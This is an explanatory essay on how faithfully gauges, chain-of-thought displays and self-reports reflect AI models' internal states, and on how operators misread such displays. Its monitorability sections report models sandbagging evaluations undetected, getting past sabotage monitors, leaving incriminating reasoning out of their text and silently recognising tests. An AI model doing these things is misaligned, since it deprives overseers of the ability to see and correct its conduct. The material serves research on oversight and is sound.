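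Monitorability declined less. When information about a user's opinions influenced the models' advice, a monitor reading the shortened text detected this nearly as well as before, and no score fell by more than 0.08. Even very short texts tended to begin by summarising the user's views. Scores fell further on medical questions that included misleading remarks, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular diagnosis. With the smallest length target, Qwen3-4B's score on these questions fell from 0.87 to 0.62. In some cases the reasoning no longer mentioned the remark, and in others it cited the remark as confirmation of a conclusion attributed to clinical grounds.

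The drop depended more on how much training had compressed a model's text than on the text's final length. One heavily compressed model wrote longer texts than another model but scored 0.49, while the other scored 0.83. A fixed minimum length would therefore be a poor safeguard. The study covers small models and short questions, so its results may not apply to agents that work for hours.

These methods put pressure on the text's length, not its content. More generally, training a model against what a display shows can make the display less informative.

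### GPT-6 Astra

Monitorability also fell from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks.

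Gizmodo reports that the system card describes the change as a "substantial decrease". The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* reports that, according to the card, Astra's monitorability was also significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths. This result makes it less likely that Astra is harder to monitor just because it writes less.

OpenAI gives several reasons not to overstate the result. The evidence comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitors. OpenAI found no sign of hidden reasoning encoded in ordinary-looking text, which suggests the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

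The fall in monitorability makes the halved number of flags harder to interpret. If the monitor in that simulation read the chain of thought, as OpenAI's internal monitoring does, fewer flags could mean that Astra misbehaved less, that its text revealed less, or both. Evidence that doesn't depend on the text, such as a record of the files and websites the model accessed, would help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

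Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, an architecture in which activations can pass through the same layers several times before the model writes a token, so more of the computation can happen without appearing as text. The safety experts Fortune consulted worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until the reasoning was completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

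### Which lessons apply to gauges?

A test modelled on the hint experiments would improve most mood meters in use. An experimenter can introduce a known influence, such as an insult from another character, and check whether the meter changes when the agent's behaviour changes.

Gauges also need a baseline like the one in Li and colleagues' second study. An alarm connected to a "desperate" vector is worth having only if it detects cheating better than someone who reads the code the model wrote. Rounding numbers is the equivalent of rewording text, and it exposed leakage in concept bottleneck models.

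The best argument for trusting a chain of thought is that, on a hard enough problem, a model has to write down its intermediate results and read them again, which ties the text to the computation. This argument doesn't apply to mood gauges, because an agent has no comparable need for a mood reading in its work. A harder task may raise Springdrift's "desperation" reading, but it won't make the agent depend more on that number.

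A gauge that copies one variable from a program has the advantage of leaving out the same things every time, so a designer can list them beside the dial. A chain of thought may mention the professor in one attempt and leave him out in the next, so researchers have to sample many texts to learn how often it omits him.

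## Can a model report its own internal state?

A designer who can't read a model's activations can ask the model to report its own state. After each step, the program might prompt an agent for "your stress level, from 0 to 10" and show the answer on a dial. Developers already collect such numbers. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) notes that Anthropic asks its models to rate their own sentiment when it assesses their welfare. The dial will match the number the model wrote, but that number may be unrelated to the model's internal state.

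### What would make the number a report?

Suppose a coding agent has failed the same test five times and rates its stress at 7. A second model that reads the log and estimates the agent's stress might also write 7, because both models learned from human writing, in which people who keep failing are stressed. If the two numbers always agree, the rating adds no information to the log. The rating is a report only if it changes when the agent's internal state changes and the visible text stays the same.

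Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a model's description of its own state to count as introspective:

- It is accurate.
- It is grounded, which means that it would change if the state were different. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may only be repeating its training.
- The influence is internal, so the model isn't inferring its state from text it has already written.
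- The model represents the fact that it is in the state before putting it into words. If an experimenter pushes a model towards the word "love", it might begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" without having registered anything about itself.

Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence for the last of these.

Confidence ratings are easier to check than mood ratings because the answers are right or wrong. If a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and 80 are correct, the rating is useful. But the model could achieve this by recognising which kinds of question are hard, as an outsider could. A stricter test compares the model with such an outsider. In 2024, Binder and colleagues found that models trained for the task predicted their own behaviour better than an equally informed second model did. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept this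 as a sign of privileged access, meaning access to something beyond the input. But they add that the model may simply have simulated its own answer, which doesn't require it to observe its own states.

Other evidence looked weaker when the model was compared with an outside classifier. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced in a model, and the model learned from examples to predict the groups. Singh and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the words' initial representations, before the model had processed them, and it did as well as the model or better. When they grouped the sentences by an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than if it had always named the larger group.

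### Carrying the one

A model's account of its own method can be plausible but wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds numbers such as 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while a parallel path worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one, then adding the tens.

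The explanation would correctly describe how most people do the arithmetic, and the model had read many like it. Nothing in ordinary training makes a model's descriptions of its arithmetic match the method it has learned.

People also give plausible accounts of causes they didn't observe. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

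Critics thought the shoppers could not be expected to report the effect of position. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that each shopper made only one choice, and the effect appears only when someone compares many shoppers. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are attending to, such as the intermediate results of a sum, but go wrong when asked about processes they never attended to.

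Confabulation about one process doesn't show that every self-report is confabulated. Researchers can test a model's self-reports by changing its internal state directly and seeing whether the report changes, whereas with people they have to infer the true cause from behaviour.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey tested whether nine Claude models could detect a concept added to their activations. To represent a word such as "bread", he recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its network and asked whether it detected one. While the model read the question and replied, he added the word's vector to its activations.

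A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning that concept. The last requirement matters because a steered model soon starts talking about the concept, such as bread, and could then work out the answer from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also injected the concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model didn't start answering yes, so the vectors weren't just making it more likely to say yes to any question.

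At these rates, if half of 100 trials include an injection, the model will report about 10 of the 50 and miss 40. A "yes" is then very likely to be right, but a "no" is right only about 50 times out of 90. A "yes" is less reliable when the state is rare, because false alarms can then outnumber true ones, as in the example of the cheating alarm. This could happen even if a test of 100 trials found no false alarms, since the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

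An injected concept can affect a model's reply even when the model denies detecting it. After an injection of "ocean", one reply denied detecting anything and then added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey didn't explain the set-up and only asked whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the rate of "yes" from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept.

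Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most reliable, but among the other models reliability didn't closely follow capability. Training also mattered, and some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals gave many false alarms. Even when a model succeeded, Lindsey could verify only that it had detected the concept and named it correctly, so a remark that the thought felt "overly intense" may be embellishment.

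### What do the models detect?

Later experiments found the effect in other companies' models and suggested that a model can detect an injected concept without being able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of usable replies, and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. Neither model gave a false alarm, though there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. They named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% of the time for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama.

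When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" in 74.8% of 4,733 cases, regardless of which concept the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but cannot identify it. If so, correct names would come from the steering itself, which makes the injected concept more likely to appear in any reply. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who get a real signal that something has happened and then invent an explanation.

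Some of the detections also reflected a tendency to say yes. At many layers, the models were as likely to report an injection in another model as in themselves. Even at a setting where Qwen passed that check, it said it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3% of coherent replies. Qwen reported its own injections more often than it made either of these claims, so the effect is real but smaller than the raw rate suggests.

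*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced part of the process in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. Some features promote "no" as the default answer. An injection activates features in earlier layers, which suppress the ones promoting "no". Naming the concept depends mostly on different, later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion.

A model's default answer when asked whether it detects an injection comes from training. Before Google trained it as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. In the finished assistant, removing a direction linked to refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A developer who changes how readily a model refuses requests may therefore also change how it answers questions about itself.

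The wording of the prompt can affect how accurately a model reports its internal state. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that background information about introspection lowered Llama-70B's accuracy at detecting injections from 75.2% to 37.9% but raised Qwen-32B's.

Singh and colleagues questioned what a correct "yes" means. They added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, often classified these trials as injections. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Both results are consistent with a general sensitivity to odd situations.

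They also argue that even perfect detection wouldn't prove introspection. A one-line rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew unusually large. Its output would depend on the internal state, but nobody would credit the rule with self-knowledge. This is a good objection to calling the ability "introspection", but a weaker objection to using it as a gauge, since a thermometer doesn't need self-knowledge either. A fair label for what these models detect would be "something unusual is happening". Labeling the gauge with moods would mislead an operator by implying that the models detect much more.

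### Rating a mood from 0 to 9

Injected concepts are artificial, but mood gauges have to work in ordinary conversations. Martorell and Bianchi tested self-reports in such conversations, using eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations. After every turn, the researchers asked it to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They left these questions and ratings out of the rest of the conversation.

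Each of the model's ratings of its own state was compared with the reading from a probe for the same state. The probes had passed two checks. Steering the model along a probe's direction changed the tone of its replies as expected, and when the model was told to be happy, for example, its replies nearly always gave higher readings.

The ratings barely followed the probe readings. Over ten turns, the average ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose while the probe readings fell. Individual ratings and readings were positively related in only 13 of the 32 combinations of model and state. In those 13, the reading explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in the rating, which would reduce the typical error in guessing the rating by about 1%.

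The link was stronger when the researchers read the probe after the question, just before the model wrote its number. In the combinations where the reading and the number were related, the reading then explained 13.6% of the variation in the number. But the question had already shifted the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the start of an ordinary reply.

Martorell and Bianchi interpret this to mean that asking about the state disturbs it. But in their control, a question about the length of the last reply moved the readings just as much, so some of the shift may come from preparing to write a single digit instead of a paragraph. They also acknowledge that a probe at that point may be reading the number the model is about to write. In any of these cases, the rating is poor evidence of the state before the question.

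Steering showed that the ratings have some connection to the model's internal state. Pushing the activations from one end of a probe's direction to the other changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations, by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, depending on the state. The researchers also steered the two smallest Llama models along 20 random directions, and only four of the eight probe effects in those models were larger than all the random ones.

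The dials would also be hard to tell apart, because a rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations, compared with 8 expected by chance. The models' self-ratings were related almost as closely to their ratings of the user as to their ratings of "the assistant". Larger models did no better at matching a rating to its own probe. All the models were compressed to save memory, and the researchers tried only one wording per state, so another format might work better.

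Models can also misreport their state when they choose a word instead of a number. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) steered Qwen2.5 models towards one of six emotions, one layer at a time, and asked them to pick the label for their current state. The label for the steered emotion became the most likely answer in at most 29 of 88 layers for anger, and in at most 7 for fear or disgust. A dial based on self-reports could therefore respond to anger but not to fear.

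### A state that models act on but don't name

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) took a direction that earlier researchers had linked to pain and added it to the activations of three open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, while they did neutral tasks. In a new turn, he asked the models whether anything had changed and gave them five possible answers: pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push, or nothing.

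The most useful control was a text-only condition, in which the model was given the reply it had written under steering, but without the pain direction in its activations. Correct answers in this condition must come from the text, so only the excess over its accuracy can count as a report of the internal state. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, that excess was below 2.5 percentage points in 106 of 108 comparisons covering pain, sadness and fear. Qwen2.5-32B did not name pain in any of 2,880 steered trials.

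A probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, so the information was available in the network when the models answered. The pain direction also affected behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain direction, compared with 16% to 29% under the sadness direction.

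Keeping the direction active during the question hardly helped. At about the strength used in the earlier research, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of replies. At a higher strength, Llama-3.1-8B named it in 37.8%, but in the control the same steered model also found pain in 38.3% of neutral passages written by someone else, so the higher rate does not show that it detected its own state. An unsteered model that read the steered replies detected pain better than the steered models did, recognising it in 15% to 79% of the replies, depending on which model had written them.

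The label "pain" may be wrong. Under steering, Llama's text contained words such as "guilty" and "worthless", but none of its 160 completions mentioned physical pain. A model in such a state might reasonably choose something other than "pain" from the list. A wrong label can't explain most of the result, though, because at the lower strength the unmodified models usually answered that nothing had changed.

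Ferrara then trained a small set of added weights to name the condition, using transcripts with identical text. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models named it correctly on every held-out task. The skill transferred poorly to states outside the training, which the models often reported as nothing or as a similar state from the training. Someone with access to the activations can therefore turn self-report into a working gauge, one state at a time, but could also connect a probe to the dial directly.

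### Which states can reach a report?

Anthropic's work on verbalisable representations suggests why a state can affect behaviour and still not appear in a report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activation patterns that a model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change at one layer affects the last layer, where the model chooses its words:

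*J*_ℓ = E[∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*]

Here *h*_ℓ,*t* denotes the activations at layer ℓ for token *t*, and *h*_final,*t*′ denotes the activations at the last layer for token *t*′, which is either the same token or a later one. E is the average over tokens and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a model's current activations by *J*_ℓ and converting the result into word scores gives a list of words that those activations tend to make the model use, now or later. Averaging picks out patterns that the model could talk about in many contexts and excludes patterns that produce a word in only one context.

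Gurnee and colleagues call the space these patterns form the J-space. Few of the patterns are strongly active at once. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", though neither word was in the prompt or the reply. Most of the model's representations lie outside the J-space. When the researchers suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning.

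These patterns are reportable partly by definition, because the researchers selected them for their effect on words. More surprisingly, the model also reasons with them. The researchers compare the J-space to the global workspace of neuroscience, a theory in which information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when the brain broadcasts it widely, but they stress that the model's architecture differs from the brain's. Much of the evidence concerns Anthropic's own models, though the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache questioned the company about the work while it was in progress (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026).

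This implies that a self-rated gauge cannot cover every internal state. If a state never enters the J-space, a model asked about it will guess from the conversation, however honest the model is. Ferrara's pain direction behaves like such a state, and applying the lens to his models would test this idea. However, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

A model may also not report a state in its J-space. In some safety tests, the model's output didn't mention that it was being tested, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. The J-space contains what a model could report, and training and the prompt affect how much of that it does report.

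### Reported and felt

Even a perfect report would establish only that a functional state exists, meaning one defined by its causes and effects. If a model rates its stress at 8 whenever a certain pattern is active, and that pattern makes it cut corners, the rating is a good gauge of the pattern. It does not show whether the model feels stressed. Gurnee and colleagues and Lindsey both leave that question open, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* adds that the workspace results do not show whether Claude has subjective experience.

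Ferrara's models almost never named the pain direction before training, but named it every time after 960 small updates to the added weights. The updates taught the models to use a label for information that was already there, so their accurate reports do not prove that they were in pain.

The models' earlier answers of "nothing" prove just as little, because a probe could read the state and their choices reflected it. Developers also often train assistants to deny having feelings. Removing that tendency from Ferrara's smaller Qwen model changed its answers without making them more accurate. Under one wording, it reported "a pattern with no emotional character" in at least 90% of trials, including those where he had injected nothing.

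## How do people misread such displays, and what reduces the error?

Suppose a coding agent has a gauge marked "stress" and the gauge reads 62. An operator can misread it even if it works exactly as designed, as the operators at Three Mile Island misread their light. Four mistakes are likely, and each concerns a different part of faithfulness:

- The operator may take a precise number for an accurate one. Two digits suggest that the program measures something finely enough for 62 to differ from 58. This is a mistake about readout accuracy.
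- The operator may take a correlate for a cause, and assume that the agent cut a corner because its stress was high. This is a mistake about causal role.
- The operator may read a human meaning into the label, and expect an agent at 62 to be flustered or to need a rest. This is a mistake about label validity.
- The operator may take what the gauge shows for all there is, and relax when it is low. Springdrift's "calm" reading stayed at 83 while a bug blocked every reply. This is a mistake about coverage.

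### Precise numbers and accurate ones

Training in machine learning only partly protects people from misreading such displays. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use software that charts how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. The model predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had built four faults into the data. In one, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the chart at that age.

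Eleven participants each had four faults to find, and together they noticed 11 out of a possible 44. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant said of the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half of them saw false charts, in which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. These people were less confident in the model than those who saw the true charts, but no less confident that the explanations were reasonable. They seem to have believed the charts and blamed the model. About two-thirds of all participants leaned towards using the model, and the false charts made no significant difference to this.

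Every chart showed a score on one axis. Between 1.9% and 5.6% of participants, depending on the chart, could accurately describe what the score meant, although all of them had a tutorial that explained it. About half didn't understand it at all, and many of them mistook it for the model's prediction. People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Kaur et al. (2024) report that several later studies, of both practitioners and ordinary users, found similar misuse and over-trust.

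Even an explanation with almost no content may win trust. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) asked 30 people to plan meals with a mock nutrition app for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten people got no explanations. Ten got empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Ten got a description of the calculation and a figure for the system's certainty.

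The three groups gave median answers of 3, 4 and 5 out of 5 when asked whether they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations. The groups given empty and real explanations tied on the other four trust questions. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four people in each of those two groups chose it, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

These numbers are small. If four out of 20 people choose the salad and explanations make no difference, all four will fall in the same group of ten about 9% of the time. The "empty" explanations also had some content. One included the claim that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to that claim rather than to the mere presence of an explanation.

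In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues later found the opposite effect on behaviour. They had people judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with an AI's prediction to help them. Some also saw explanations designed to be plausible but not faithful, and fewer of these people followed the AI. So a plausible explanation doesn't reliably make people comply, and its effect probably depends on how confident they already are in their own judgement. Eiband and colleagues suggest comparing a real explanation with an empty one as well as with none. For a gauge, a fear meter with shuffled readings can serve as the empty version.

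### Correlates and causes

If the agent cuts a corner while its gauge reads 62, an operator will naturally assume the two are connected. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested how well people infer such connections in a model's written reasoning. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later one. If the later sentence changed in meaning, it depended on the deleted sentence.

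In one example, a model had to work out how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence gave the length of each sprint as 60 metres. Participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences the model had needed to write it. The right answer was a sentence that only said the model would break the problem down step by step. Without that sentence, the model wrote about what it should find first instead of giving the sprint length. Another of the four sentences restated the problem, including the 60 metres, and looks like the obvious choice.

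Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 such questions, with a bonus for high scores. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Even when at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, it was the right one only about 40% of the time.

The test is harsh on participants because someone who chose the sentence restating the length of a sprint might have been right that the model used it and wrong only about the effect of deleting it. The length also appears in the original question, so the model still has a copy after the deletion, much as agent D could still flee after an experimenter had set its fear to zero. But people can't see such backups on a screen, so the result is still a good reason not to infer causes from a display. An operator who wants to know whether stress affects the agent needs the result of an experiment.

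### Human meanings

A display of thinking can make a chatbot seem more or less caring. *Watching AI Think*, a January 2026 experiment, had people talk to a chatbot about problems with their habits and feelings. It compared three versions, which showed either no thinking before replying, emotionally supportive thoughts, or thoughts that emphasised expertise. The versions differed significantly in how empathetic people found the chatbot, how well understood they felt and how much they trusted it. The experimenters had chosen the tone of the thoughts, so a warm train of thought is poor evidence that the process behind it resembles concern.

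People also supply meanings that a display doesn't contain. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, one data scientist who saw false charts put together a story about a married, college-educated person in full-time work, and concluded that the model's prediction of a high income made "actual sense". The story was plausible because the participant already knew who tends to earn more, so it would have been just as plausible whatever the model had computed.

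This habit can also lead people to trust a system less than it deserves. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people an image classifier with explanations that varied in how much sense they made to a human. When the explanations made little sense, people significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though they had watched it work. A network may well classify pictures correctly using features that mean nothing to a person, and a faithful display of those features would then look worse than an unfaithful one. In such cases, developers who choose a display by asking users which one they trust will tend to pick the unfaithful one.

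### What the display leaves out

The largest experiments on this subject used a model so simple that its whole formula fits on the screen. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in all. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model's predictions. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions, but only some saw the formula, which used either two or eight facts about each flat.

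The two-fact formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who saw it were better than any other group at guessing what the model would predict. But in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight inputs, even though they rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary flats. People's stated trust in a display may therefore reveal little about how they use it.

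The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and doesn't adjust for the strange layout, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The researchers found the same result with another 750 people after scaling the prices down to typical American levels.

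The odd flat was invented, so it had no true price, but people who estimated its price without any model gave lower figures. The two-fact formula visibly left out bedrooms, so anyone who compared it with the description could have found the gap. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula took up people's attention, so fewer of them noticed the layout. A mistake may also have helped people who saw the model's prediction without the formula. They assumed the model would allow for the layout, guessed that its prediction would be low, and may have stuck close to that guess when they gave their own price.

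Omissions are just as hard to spot in written reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) inserted errors into chains of thought and asked people to find them. Participants rarely noticed a missing step, perhaps because they filled it in themselves, as listeners do in conversation. Those who agreed with the model's verdict trusted it more and found fewer of its errors.

### What helped people catch errors

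In their fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed half of 800 people a warning in red whenever a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who got the warning corrected the model more, and for them, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. Without the warning, the formula still did harm, even though nobody in this experiment had to guess the model's prediction first. An earlier guess could not have influenced their answers, which supports the explanation that the numbers distracted people.

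The experimenters knew which flats the model would get wrong, so their warning named the problem exactly and never raised a false alarm. Real warnings lack this advantage. The experimenters suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases, but it would make mistakes of its own, and operators might learn to ignore it.

Asking people for their own answer first may also help. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every flat before they heard about the model, and the formula then did no detectable harm. But that experiment differed from the first two in other ways, such as a shorter training phase, so the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the warning. An operator using the stress gauge could look at the agent's recent work and decide whether to step in before seeing the reading.

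The form of the display also affects how well people read it. The people Kaur and colleagues surveyed used one of two charting tools. One was for models with a separate curve for each input, and the other, SHAP, divides the credit for a black box's prediction among its inputs. People who used the first tool read their charts more accurately and with less effort. In the first two experiments on the prices of flats, people who saw the complete eight-fact formula did worse than those who saw any other version of the model. Hiding details until someone asks for them is a sensible response, though Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer it as an idea to test.

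Other tools try to find the errors for the user. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents one that looks for errors in chains of thought. Its designers first surveyed nine experienced users, and eight said they reviewed such reasoning sometimes or often, so there is some demand for this help.

### Seeing, understanding and governing

In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018) object to the idea that showing people the inside of a system lets them control it. They say this idea assumes that observation gives insight, insight gives knowledge, and knowledge gives the power to hold a system to account. They list ten ways this reasoning can fail, and several apply to gauges.

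People can see a mechanism without understanding it. When image-recognition systems gave offensive labels to photographs of Black people, the engineers had full access to the code and still couldn't say exactly where the fault was. Ananny and Crawford argue that people learn how a complex system works by interacting with it, which is also a reason to clamp a variable rather than just watch it. They add that a view of a changing system shows it only at one moment. Openness also achieves little if the people who see a fault have no power to correct it.

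They mainly recommend looking across a system, at the people and institutions around the code, as well as inside it. Suppose a companion app has a "loneliness" meter that rises whenever the user logs off. The meter might be accurate, and the number it shows might cause the character to send a plaintive message. The user would still not know that the company had tuned the number to bring people back, which may be the most important fact about it.

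This is a strong argument against treating a display as a form of oversight, but a much weaker one against displays themselves. *Seeing without knowing* itself accepts that holding a system accountable may require access to its code. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which flats their model would misprice because they could see how much it added to the price for a bathroom. They had time to study the formula, whereas the people it hindered were making quick estimates.

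An imperfect instrument can be very useful to someone who knows its limits. The iron in a ship pulls its magnetic compass away from north by an amount that depends on the ship's heading. Navigators measure the error on each heading, record it on a deviation card kept near the compass, and measure it again after major changes to the ship. With the card, the crew can steer by the compass even though it remains inaccurate.

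### A record to publish beside a gauge

A builder could publish a similar card with a gauge. This one is for the invented "stress" gauge:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Where the number comes from | A fixed formula outside the language model: 0.6 × the percentage of the last ten tool calls that failed, plus 0.4 × the percentage of the token budget spent. "Stress" is a short name for these two things. |
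| Whether behaviour depends on it | Yes, in one respect. The program puts the number into the agent's prompt at every turn, and nothing else reads it. |
| Clamping results | 400 tasks at each value, with everything else unchanged. With the number held at 10, 50 and 90, the agent asked for help in 11%, 12% and 24% of tasks. It tampered with the tests in 3%, 3% and 4%, a difference that chance could explain. |
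| Conditions tested | Repairs to Python programs, lasting under 30 minutes, with one agent and instructions in English. |
| Known blind spots | Misses tool calls that succeed but return wrong results. Rises during long, easy jobs. Counts a broken tool as stress. Doesn't read the model's activations. |
| Last rechecked | Formula and display: 21 September 2026. Clamping: 3 August 2026. The developer replaced the language model on 18 September, so the clamping results are out of date. |

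With this card, an operator can work out what 62 might mean. Seven failed calls out of ten and half the budget spent give 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62. Four failed calls out of ten and 95% of the budget spent also give 62, though the second agent may just be near the end of a long job. Spending another tenth of the budget could account for the difference between 58 and 62.

The clamping results also count against the guess that stress makes the agent cut corners. Setting the number high made the old model ask for help but had no detectable effect on tampering. With 400 tasks at each value, the test could have missed a rise in tampering of two or three percentage points. The failures that raise the number might still lead to tampering in some other way, so the gauge could be a useful warning even if the number itself doesn't cause tampering.

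Experiments support some items on the card better than others. There is good evidence for recording clamping results and dependence, because equally convincing displays can differ completely on both. A CoinRun agent's value estimate, for example, could be removed after training without changing any of its actions. There is also direct evidence that a result may not hold once the model changes. The same mood paragraph made townspeople played by one language model more believable and those played by a smaller model less believable. Evidence also supports recording test conditions, since Anthropic's probe for lasting emotions identified them in artificial dialogues but gave readings with little emotional meaning on ordinary documents. How often to recheck a gauge and how many conditions to cover are matters of engineering judgement.

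All of that evidence concerns the systems, so it shows that the information is worth having but not that operators will use it. The best evidence from users supports listing blind spots, since the warning about odd flats worked. But that warning appeared next to the flat it applied to, whereas most of the data scientists who had a tutorial still couldn't explain the score. A list of blind spots on a separate page may help as little as the tutorial did. The gauge itself could show a blind spot when it applies, for instance by adding "mostly budget" whenever the budget accounts for more than half of the reading. It does in the second case above, where it contributes 38 of the 62 points.

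The advice to state where the number comes from rests mainly on judgement, since none of these user studies tested a card of this kind. An auditor needs the formula to recompute a reading, but the tutorial results suggest that a busy operator probably won't absorb it. A developer could test the card by giving some operators the gauge alone and others the gauge with its card, then counting how often each group steps in when the agent needs help and when it doesn't. A third group could get the gauge with a card of the same length from a different gauge, to check whether any official-looking table has the same effect.
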